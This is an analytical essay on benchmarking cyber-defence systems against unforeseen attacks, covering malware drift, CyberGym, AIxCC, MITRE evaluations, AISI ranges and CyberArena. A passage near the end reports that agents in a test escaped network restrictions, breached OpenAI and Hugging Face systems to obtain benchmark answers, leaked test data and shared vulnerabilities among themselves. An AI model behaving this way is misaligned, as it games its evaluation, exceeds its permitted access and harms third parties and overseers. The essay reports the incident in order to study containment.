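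Malware that appears after a detector is trained is also not necessarily unforeseen. The detector that aged best in *AsmRAG* looks up older programs with similar machine code, and its F1 fell only from 0.968 to 0.951. The paper attributes this to new variants sharing malicious logic with old samples. If so, the detector did well because most of the later malware was related to malware it had already seen. A benchmark therefore needs to report results separately for families that first appear after the training date. Large collections make this more practical. *McNdroid* (2026), for example, has 858,859 Android samples from 1,354 families, with ready-made splits into past and future.

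The usual remedy for drift is to have experts label some new samples and then retrain the detector, although the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently. Another approach is to let the detector withhold a verdict. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes several such systems, including Transcend and its successor, Transcendent. Both use conformal evaluation, which compares a new file with known examples of the detector's predicted class. If the file fits that class worse than, say, 99% of the known examples, the system withholds the verdict and an analyst can take over. *DRMD* (2025) trains a single system to classify a file, reject it or request a label for it.

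When an attack is unforeseen, "unknown" is a much better answer than "harmless". A time-ordered test can measure how often a detector gives that answer. The test also has to count how many files overall the detector declines to classify, because a detector that sends every third file to an analyst might be useless even if it classifies the rest perfectly.

Labelling the apps correctly is a harder problem. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. They labelled an app harmless if no scanner flagged it and malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the source collection, which are probably among the hardest to judge. If every scanner missed a malicious app, it would be labelled harmless, and the test would count a correct detection as a false alarm. Scanner results also take about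 a year to stabilise. A time-ordered test can therefore include attacks that nobody had foreseen on the training date, but only if somebody has recognised them since.

Network intrusion detection lacks the data for such tests. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and that a single snapshot cannot show drift however researchers split it. Zaro's test on the latest 30% of each attack family, for instance, used later parts of the same recordings. Someone would have to record comparable traffic with reliable timestamps for years, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) stresses for malware.

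### Keeping the test secret, and replacing it

Builders can't control what a language model has read, but they can limit the test to incidents from after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. They can also use older incidents and check whether the model does better on the ones it could have read about.

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, allows this check. It contains 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in real open-source software. An agent receives a program's source code and a short description of a flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a successor benchmark, in which agents must find a flaw without a description and also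 repair it.

| Benchmark and model | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both papers conclude that memory has little effect. This is plausible because the agent has to produce a working input, which public reports often don't include. (The BOTS v1 questions, by contrast, have short answers that a model could remember.) But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both did about 40% worse on the newer flaws, and a real effect could easily go undetected in samples this small. GPT-4.1's figure rests on eight successes in 142 attempts.

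A public test also becomes less useful when systems get good at it. When CyberGym launched in June 2025, the best model in its main comparison solved 17.9% of the tasks. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) lists a Microsoft system at 95.6%. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that differences between the top scores no longer mean much, partly because some remaining failures come from mismatches between the description, the fix and the answer key.

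The tasks in BB Arena, a benchmark of attacks on websites and web services, are private. Its 100 practice targets come from the builder's unpublished research, and each requires four steps. A step counts only if the target's checking program detected it and the agent's record contains the matching proof. In the results of 25 November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22 of the 100.

A low score on a secret test is hard to interpret, though, because outsiders can't tell whether the other 78 targets are difficult or some of them are broken. BB Arena's builder also sells similar targets as training data for AI models, so it benefits if models seem to need more training. The test is also hard to keep secret, because a model that runs on its maker's servers receives the tasks during the test, and the builder has to trust the maker not to keep them.

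Governments have an even stronger reason for secrecy, since a good test of attacking skill can also serve as a guide for attackers. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that US agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing frontier models. Few outsiders will be able to check its results, which is a loss because outside checks find mistakes. Researchers could rebuild the faulty records in CIC-IDS2017 only because the raw traffic was public, and depthfirst could describe CyberGym's mismatches only because it could see the tasks.

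A held-back attack no longer works as a surprise once somebody publishes it, so a builder can't keep one set of attacks both secret and open to public inspection. Replacing the set regularly is a reasonable compromise. The builder uses a sealed set for, say, six months, then publishes it for everyone to inspect and starts the next one. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed set at the start would let outsiders confirm later that nobody had altered it. In the meantime, a few outsiders could inspect the set under a confidentiality agreement.

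Replacing the attacks makes scores harder to compare, since a lower score in the second half of the year may only mean that the new attacks are harder. The builder can check by rerunning some older systems on the new set. Even an unchanged set can become easier as knowledge of its flaws spreads. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark in which AI models attack real phones, databases and other systems, therefore allows comparisons only between models that took the same version of the test at the same time.

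Replacing tasks also takes a lot of work, although automation helps. Shi and colleagues had software agents set up the tests that check whether a repaired program still works, then asked experts to review the results. The experts rejected 26% of the results they reviewed, but the benchmark still grew from 615 tasks to 920. Sealed sets built this way hold few surprises for the builder, who has seen every answer. Their main use is to keep the answers from the systems being tested.

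### Answers that a program can check

A test of finding software flaws has the unusual advantage that it can confirm flaws its builders didn't know about. Many dangerous flaws let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch. Developers can build a program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that deliberately crash it when this happens. If an agent submits an input that causes such a crash, the flaw is real, even if it isn't in the test's answer key.

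CyberGym uncovered unknown flaws by accident. Wang and colleagues ran each submitted input on the program before and after the official repair, and an agent succeeded if its input crashed only the unrepaired version. But 759 inputs also crashed the repaired version, so it still had a flaw. Of these, 35 still crashed the latest version of the software, and the researchers traced them by hand to nine previously unknown flaws, which had been present for an average of at least 969 days. Other crashes showed that 18 official repairs were incomplete.

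The researchers then had two models search 431 current projects with no description to guide them. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22. Four were the same, so the models found 25 different flaws between them, which brought the total to 34. GPT-5's 22 flaws came from 56 crashes, and people still had to do part of the checking by working out which crashes had the same cause and which flaws were already known.

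In *CyberGym-E2E*, GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in 65.9% of the tasks but repaired the listed flaw in only 22.2%, so a benchmark that accepted only the listed flaw would have missed two thirds of the successes. Not all of the other flaws were new discoveries, because the test uses old versions of software whose flaws others may have found since. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) makes this distinction for attacks on web applications. Some of the unlisted flaws that agents found there were already public, and others were unknown, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

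### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest test to combine planted and unknown flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA. For the final in August 2025, seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. According to *SoK*, a study of the competition's records (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws themselves, taking ideas from old ones, so that language models could not have seen the new flaws in training.

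| | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 63 planted flaws | 54 | 43 |
| Real flaws, DARPA's count in August 2025 | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws, later count by Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 |

The first two rows come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so even people who plant the flaws can miscount them. The teams repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C, according to Trail of Bits' slides from the event, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

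Many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 using only fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs. The teams' systems found another 22 that fuzzing had missed, often by working out a complicated file format or a condition that random inputs would almost never meet. But the ranking depended largely on which systems kept running. Wireshark, a network-analysis program, took up about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Nobody had planned this test, but it was fair, because a defence that stops working on unusual software is of little use.

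The detection rate for the planted flaws was 86% (54 of 63). No such rate can be calculated for the 25 real flaws found, because nobody knows how many the software contained. Such totals can be roughly estimated from the overlap between different systems' findings. In CyberGym's open search, GPT-5 found four of GPT-4.1's seven flaws, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the flaws such agents could find, its 22 imply a total of nearly 40. This estimate is probably too low, because both models tend to find the easy flaws, and it leaves out any flaw that neither could have found. Even without a total, systems that search the same software at the same time can be ranked by how many real flaws they find.

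Repairs are harder to check than discoveries, because a crash proves that a flaw exists, but a repair can stop the crash without removing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues had the planted flaws repaired by Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal repair agent from the winning team's system. Experts then read the repairs that passed every automatic check, and rejected 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of MultiRetrieval's. Some repairs stopped an endless loop by adding a fixed limit instead of removing its cause, and one made an image program produce the wrong colours at the edges. Automatic scores for repairs can therefore be far too high.

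The checks also detect only kinds of harm that somebody defined in advance. CyberGym covers memory errors, which made up about 71% of the zero-day flaws that Jibunoh and colleagues counted. A memory check would not have caught Log4Shell, because the logger ran as written and misused no memory. The competition's Java challenges included other kinds of flaw, such as command injection, but each kind needs its own check. An agent can surprise the builders with where a flaw is and how to trigger it, but the checks would miss a flaw that causes a new kind of harm.

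### Is there a similar check for intrusions?

Intrusion detection has no equivalent of the crash. Suppose an agent reports that a thief used an employee's account at 3 a.m. No program can check this by replaying the login, because the thief and the employee would leave the same record. Whether the login was an intrusion depends on who was at the keyboard and whether they had permission, and the logs don't contain either fact. If the alert isn't in the answer key, the builder can't tell whether it is a discovery or a false alarm.

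The closest substitute is a controlled attack whose effects the builder records. *FrontierCyber* already does this for attackers. Irregular sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a secret value that an agent can get only by reaching that goal, but it plants no flaws and prescribes no route. It also places markers along the way, such as an app with a unique name that it installed on one phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to list a phone's other apps, so if that name appears in the reasoning of a model that has access only to the browser, the model has probably got past a barrier. Irregular can therefore confirm a break-in without knowing in advance how it would happen.

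The same arrangement could test a defender. The builder would set up a copy of a company network, hide a secret value in a place such as the payroll database, and let an attacker try to reach it by any route. Software on the network would record every command the attacker gave and every program those commands started. The defending system would see only the ordinary telemetry, and the builder would compare its alerts with the record of the attack. Unlike the answer key based on Sigma rules, this record would not depend on a detection rule matching the attack first. An alert about something the attacker really did would earn credit even if nobody had seen the method before.

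This is still less certain than a crash. The trail can break, for instance when an attacker changes a setting and the system acts on it a week later. The record of the attacker's actions also includes steps that no defender could reasonably call malicious, such as opening an ordinary folder, so the builder has to decide which ones count. The check works only in a closed network, where everything the attacker didn't do is harmless by construction. The builder has to simulate that harmless activity, which brings back the risk of accidental clues. On a real company's network the background activity would be real, but an alert that matched nothing in the attacker's record might point to a second, real intruder.

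Recording an attack's effects does not make the attack new. If the attacker follows a published list of techniques, the builder gets accurate labels for a predictable attack.

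## Can live attackers supply the surprise?

An attacker who chooses methods during a test and adapts to the defence can surprise even the people who set up the test. Not every live test allows this. For example, MITRE's evaluations of commercial security products imitate hacking groups that the vendors hear about in advance. AI attackers can now find routes through a test network that its builders didn't know existed, but the tests that show this usually have no defender.

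### What a reacting attacker adds

A recorded attack continues the same way whatever the defender does. If a defending agent locks a stolen account, the next events in the recording still come from that account. A live intruder would switch to another account or stop activity for a week, and the agent would have to find the intruder again from different signs. A recording can therefore test whether a defender notices an attack, but not whether it can keep track of an attacker who adapts.

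A modest change in an attacker's priorities can greatly increase a defender's losses. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulation in which a team of AI agents defends a company network against a scripted attacker. The team loses points when users can't work or the attacker does damage. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) ran the two standard defenders against the usual attacker and against a version with the same actions but different priorities. The altered attacker took full control of machines faster, went back to them more often and spent more of its time doing damage. One defender's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and the other's from 136 to 843.

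Any defender would probably have lost more points, because the altered attacker spends more time on the actions that reduce the defender's score. Still, the result shows how much a defender's score depends on the opponent. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that, in simulated games between learning programs, the type of attacker affected the outcome more than the defender's method did.

### Who knows what beforehand

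In a live exercise, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. The organisers and a few managers first agree on the red team's goal, such as taking control of the system that manages everyone's accounts, and on which systems it must leave alone. In a no-notice exercise, the blue team doesn't know that an exercise is happening. The red team records what it does, and afterwards the two sides compare this record with the blue team's alerts.

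CISA runs exercises of this kind on real organisations in its SILENTSHIELD programme. Its red team imitates a capable adversary until it reaches its goals, then switches to a wider range of tools, including those of less skilled attackers, to see what it takes for the defenders to notice. The team leaves the logs intact so that the defenders can investigate, and later suggests ways to detect the same behaviour whatever tool is used.

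In August 2026 CISA published the results of two simultaneous red-team exercises, at a government services body and a water company. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), one blue team caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 2 to 20 minutes. The other never responded, because it missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones. The red team read the second team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. Despite the first team's quick response, the red team took over the whole Windows domain, the system that controls accounts and permissions, at both organisations. A benchmark therefore needs to score noticing an intrusion, responding to it and stopping it separately.

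The red team did little that was new. At one organisation it got in with default passwords and then exploited badly configured security certificates, although it did alter a well-known mapping tool to evade antivirus signatures. An attacker with a goal has no reason to invent a method if the default password still works. Live attackers are likely to produce surprises only when familiar methods fail or when the organisers ask for surprises.

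In the 2026 US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, ten student teams defended a network against a red team of security professionals. The students know they will be attacked, but the organisers expect the red team to use custom malware that the students have never seen. *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (The Star, 2026) explains that a team loses points whenever the attackers get into its machines and steal data. Teams of AI agents could take the same test.

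If points depend only on theft, though, a defender can score well by switching everything off. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) avoided this by measuring harm from the attack and harm from the defence separately. Over 134 episodes, with two attacker strategies and varying networks, the automated defender that best limited the attacker also did the most harm through its own measures.

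### MITRE's open-book test

MITRE has run its ATT&CK Evaluations for companies every year since 2019. The evaluations test endpoint detection and response products, which watch individual computers for signs of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) describes how MITRE picks real hacking groups and imitates their techniques with Caldera, its automated attack software. In 2024 it used 31 techniques from the ransomware group LockBit, 16 from the ransomware group CL0P and 14 from North Korean hackers.

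The vendors know roughly what to expect. When MITRE (2024) invited them to take part in January 2024, it announced that the round would cover common ransomware behaviour and North Korean attacks on Macs. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test". In the 2024 round, each vendor also had a day to change its product's settings, for instance by adding detection rules, and then repeat the tests, according to Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. This format is a sensible way to help vendors improve, and it lets buyers see how a product copes with a particular group of attackers. But a product that catches an attack after its vendor has read the announcement and adjusted the settings has not dealt with an unforeseen attack.

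A perfect result can also mislead buyers about known attacks. NetSPI, a security-testing company, points out that MITRE tries one way of carrying out a technique, but readers assume the result covers every way, including those the product might miss.

Until 2024, vendors could raise their detection figures by alerting on nearly everything. MITRE then added harmless background activity and began to count false positives. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports 20 harmless events in the detection test and 30 in the blocking test. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, told the news site CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, a comment that MITRE reproduces.

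Twenty harmless events are far too few to show that a product rarely raises false alarms, though they are enough to expose one that raises them very often. A product that wrongly flags one harmless event in ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20, yet on a real network it would overwhelm its owners with alerts within an hour.

Techzine gives the following figures for recent rounds. MITRE imitates different groups each year, so the results are only roughly comparable.

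| Round | Vendors taking part | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Below 50% for two thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

The jump in 2025 doesn't show that products suddenly got better, because many of the weaker vendors had left. Some large vendors left too, Microsoft in June 2025 and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks in September. All three gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, writes that the decision lets Microsoft focus its resources on its own security programme and new products, and SentinelOne (2025) also cites product development priorities.

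MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine that the tests do take up a lot of the vendors' staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 round too hard and that it had let a yearly planning forum with the vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", though CrowdStrike took part and announced 100% detection. Palo Alto Networks, one of the three companies, may not have feared a bad result, since it says its product had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. But a vendor with that record has little to gain from another round and risks spoiling it.

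For the 2026 round, MITRE promised a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results", which should make the scores harder for vendors to embellish. It also planned to revive the forum, where vendors help set the test's objectives. That may bring some of them back, but they would also learn what to expect in the test. A voluntary test whose results vendors use in advertising will probably never contain much that they can't prepare for.

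### A range that was meant to last

Human red teams are expensive and slow, and AI models can now do comparable work in hours. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attack and defence.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten, and completed Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had beaten before, in three of ten.

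AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The range has strong security controls, and the builders planted no route for an attacker to find. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), both OpenAI models took control of the research network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

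Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the range and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models got no instructions beyond the goal. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

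This result is encouraging for a benchmark of defenders. The models found the routes themselves, so the attack was new to the people who ran the test. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median cost of only $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a dozen attacks would cost about $2,000. A builder would still have to check how much the routes differed, because repeats of the same route would add no new surprise.

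Zero Energy shows almost nothing about defence, however, because its machines had automatic protection but there was no security team or AI to respond to alerts. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which might have given a competent team plenty of time to notice the attack. But the model might have worked more quietly if there had been signs that somebody was watching.

The attack was also easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the range's router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip the outer defences. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons and disabled the models' own safeguards. Real networks contain mistakes too, and specialists who were trying to build something secure had missed this one.

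Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that AI attackers are better at breaking in than at staying hidden. In September, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's tasks on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It evaded security tools 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If evasion is lagging, a defender that catches today's AI attackers may still miss a patient human attacker.

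Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had beaten a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. Both findings can be right because the targets were different, but anyone who had planned a defence around the first finding would have had to reconsider that plan.

Fixed tests of attacking skill are becoming too easy just as fast. In August 2026, when CyberGym was little more than a year old, a system from the security company TrendAI scored 97% on it, according to the company's press release, *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Tests built from fresh material still show differences between systems. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by noze, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of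 the previous three months.

A benchmark that tests defenders against an AI attacker has this problem too. A defender that beats this year's attacker may fail against next year's, so the builders have to keep replacing the attacker. Old and new scores are then hard to compare, as they are when a test set is replaced, so the builders should publish the attacker's name and version beside every score.

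### 466 matches between agents

CyberArena tests AI agents on defence as well as attack. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina Tech (新浪科技), describes 466 matches that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions ran between 12 agents. In each match, two agents attack each other's online service while defending their own.

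1. A match has three rounds of 20 minutes.
2. At the start of each round, the system hides new secret values, called flags, in both services. Flags stolen in the last round stop counting.
3. Each agent tries to steal the other's flag. It may also rewrite or restart its own service, and its repairs stay in place for later rounds.
4. Automatic checks test whether each service still does its normal job, so an agent that protects itself by shutting down loses points.

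The score has three equal parts: the rounds in which an agent stole a flag, the rounds in which it kept its own, and how well its service kept working. An earlier study, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), shows why the last part matters. In 23 similar contests, agents repaired their services 54.3% of the time but broke into the opponent's only 28.3% of the time. This defensive advantage vanished once the services had to stay available.

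GPT-5.6 Sol came first in CyberArena with 78.6 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 73.8. A second way of calculating the ranking reversed their order, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, came third with 68.5 points. It cost $4.70 a match, compared with $30.60 for Claude Opus 5.

The contest also measured how much a reacting opponent matters. The researchers took 30 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve when nobody defended the target. By the third round of a match, the three models captured the flag on these challenges in only 52%, 37% and 35% of cases. Much of this drop probably came from opponents repairing the flaw, though some may have come from the format, which gave each agent 20 minutes to both attack and defend.

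Speed made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to first repair was 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the other models. In one match against Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol stole the flag within a minute and repaired its own service half a minute later. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the same flaw and two variants that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but it waited until the nineteenth minute to install all the repairs together, and it lost every round.

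Repairs often did not prevent further losses. After losing a flag, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the next one 44% of the time, and the other models lost it 62% of the time on average. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) also warns that a repair may stop the original attack but fail against the next one. Replaying a recorded attack would not reveal this weakness, because the defender has already blocked that attack.

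CyberArena is nevertheless a weak test of detection. An agent can defend itself by finding the flaw in its own code without looking for an intruder, although in one match the defender did write a program to watch incoming traffic. The challenges are also drawn from older contests (14) and publicly known flaws (26), so an agent may be surprised by an opponent's timing or a variant of a known attack, but is unlikely to face a new kind of attack.

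Sina Tech compares the scores to chess ratings and argues that they can't hit a ceiling because the opponents keep improving. That is an advantage over CyberGym, but a rating only measures how well an agent does relative to the others. If all 12 agents overlook the same kind of attack, that doesn't affect their ratings.

### Habits and shared blind spots

Every test opponent has limited time. A CyberArena attacker has 20 minutes, while a government-backed intruder can wait for months. Red teams also have favourite tools, so a company that hires the same team every year may end up well defended only against that team.

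Using different teams helps. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that teams with AI worked faster in contests run by the training company Hack The Box, but the top human team solved more challenges. Newer models may have closed that gap since August. But humans would be worth including even if weaker, as long as they tried things the models did not.

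Organisers can also give extra points for methods that nobody has used in earlier rounds. If a familiar method works nine times in ten and a new one three times in ten, the new one must earn more than three times as many points to be worth trying. Someone must also judge what counts as new, or attackers could collect the bonus for trivial changes such as renaming a file. The attacking teams would still have limited budgets, so a good result against them applies only to attackers with similar time and money.

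AI attackers may also miss the same methods as AI defenders, because models from different companies learn from much the same public writing about security. If both models miss a method that is absent from that writing, the network will appear secure in the test. CyberArena offers some indirect evidence of this overlap. Models that attacked well also tended to defend well, with a correlation of 0.85, and in the match described above both models found the same flaw independently. However, being good at attacking one type of flaw did not reliably make a model good at defending against it.

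Nobody seems to have measured shared blind spots directly, but a first test would not be hard to run. The organisers could test each defending agent against attackers built on the same model, attackers built on other companies' models, and human attackers. If an agent caught 90% of the attacks from its own model but only 60% of those from people, a test using only same-model attackers would have greatly overstated how well the agent defends against people.

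### When a test reaches real systems

A live attacker can also do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents with reduced safeguards on a security benchmark. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* recounts that the agents used previously unknown flaws to get around the network restrictions, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the benchmark's solutions. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees later said the agents had set up a message board to share the vulnerabilities they found.

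The usual safeguard is to run such tests in a range with no outside connection. But the July agents were restricted too, and they got past their restrictions by using flaws that nobody knew about. A range for attackers this capable therefore has to be physically separate, or at least have a barrier that its builders have tested against the same models. It should contain no real passwords, and the answer key should be somewhere the agents can't reach, since the July agents broke out to get the answers. Zero Energy's faulty router only made the test easier, but a similar mistake at the outer edge of the range could have let the models out.

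Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Zorz reports that AISI acknowledges a network without cloud services is unusual today, because most organisations depend on outside companies for logins and security tools. A range can't connect to those services without opening a way out. The builders could copy the services into the range, but an attacker would then miss any flaw that exists only in the real ones.

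## How should the scoring reward catching the unexpected?

When a test includes attacks that are new to a detector, the scoring determines whether catching them improves its result. If the score doesn't penalise false alarms, developers can raise it by flagging everything unfamiliar. An average over all attacks can hide a near-total failure on new ones. Better scoring caps the number of false alarms, reports results on unseen attacks separately, and includes harmless events that are as new to the detector as the attacks. Deciding how much unseen attacks should count is harder, because nobody knows how common or damaging they will be.

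### Ten million events, a hundred of them malicious

Suppose a company's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 76% of the malicious events, the best detector's average on unseen families in Zaro's test, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the rate that test allowed. Each day it raises 76 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. An analyst who opens an alert at random has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of finding an attack.

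If the false-positive rate were 0.001%, the detector would raise only about 100 false alerts a day, and 43% of all alerts would be true if it still caught 76% of the attacks. But it would need a higher threshold to flag fewer harmless events, so it would miss attacks that scored just above the old one.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through this problem in 2000. The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious, and

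share of alerts that are true = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Axelsson imagined a small office that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches everything needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are true. The detection rate affects this share much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% while the false-positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, the share of true alarms falls only from 66% to 58%.

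When Axelsson wrote, nobody had measured how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Measurements cited in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) still support this arithmetic. They come from a real security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks accounted for 0.01% of them, or roughly two to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed. A further 49% were correct matches on activity that turned out to have a business reason, so about half of the alerts wasted staff time even though the rules had worked as written.

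A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts it produces per day. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) evaluates industrial-plant detectors that make one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. A 1% rate would give them about 29 false alarms a day, which a team might manage, while the same rate on the network above would produce 100,000.

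### Scoring at a fixed alert budget

Benchmark builders can score each detector by the share of attacks it catches within a false-alert budget set in advance, such as ten a day. They rank the detector's alerts from most to least suspicious and go down the list until they reach that limit. This avoids a problem with AUROC, which can be high for a detector that catches almost nothing at a realistic threshold.

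*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) scored detection systems this way on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The simulation included 26 types of attack and about 415,000 events a day.

| System | False alerts a day at its own setting | Detection at its own setting | Detection within ten false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules applied to single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
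| Learned habits of each person and machine | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless cases | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Weak signals combined across linked accounts and machines | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The fixed rules have the highest detection rate in the table, but they raise false alerts on about 1% of all events. Even with a budget of 100 alerts a day, they find only 1% of the attacks.

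A benchmark has to fix the budget for false alerts before anyone sees the results, or developers will choose the one that suits their detector. Scoring down a ranked list also in effect picks the best threshold using the correct labels, which no defender has. When Canale set thresholds on some simulated worlds and tested them on seven others, the best systems caught about as many attacks as before, but each exceeded ten false alerts a day in two to four of the seven worlds. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) likewise warns that a threshold set on harmless data may not produce a stable number of false alerts. A benchmark should therefore also report how far each detector overshot the budget.

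A score at a fixed budget applies only to networks of similar size. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, one system's detection rate within the budget fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to compete with ten times as much harmless activity for the same ten places.

Developers can also game the budget by packing a thousand suspicious events into what counts as one alert, which an analyst may need all day to read. Canale partly guards against this by also counting dossiers, each of which contains all the alerts about one account or machine within 24 hours. A budget in analyst hours would be better, but much more expensive to measure.

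### Two detectors and a change of winner

Suppose that two detectors stay within the same alert budget. Detector A catches 99.9% of known attacks and 23% of unseen ones, almost exactly the rates of the FT-Transformer in Zaro's test. Detector B, which is invented, catches 95% and 60%. If a share u of the attacks in a benchmark are unseen, the overall detection rate is

(1 − u) × rate on known attacks + u × rate on unseen attacks

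| Share of attacks that are unseen | Detector A | Detector B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 98.0% | 94.1% | A |
| 10% | 92.2% | 91.5% | A |
| 50% | 61.5% | 77.5% | B |

B overtakes A when unseen attacks make up more than 11.7% of the benchmark. A builder who includes 10% will recommend A, and one who includes 13% will recommend B, although neither has any good evidence about the mix a defender will face next year.

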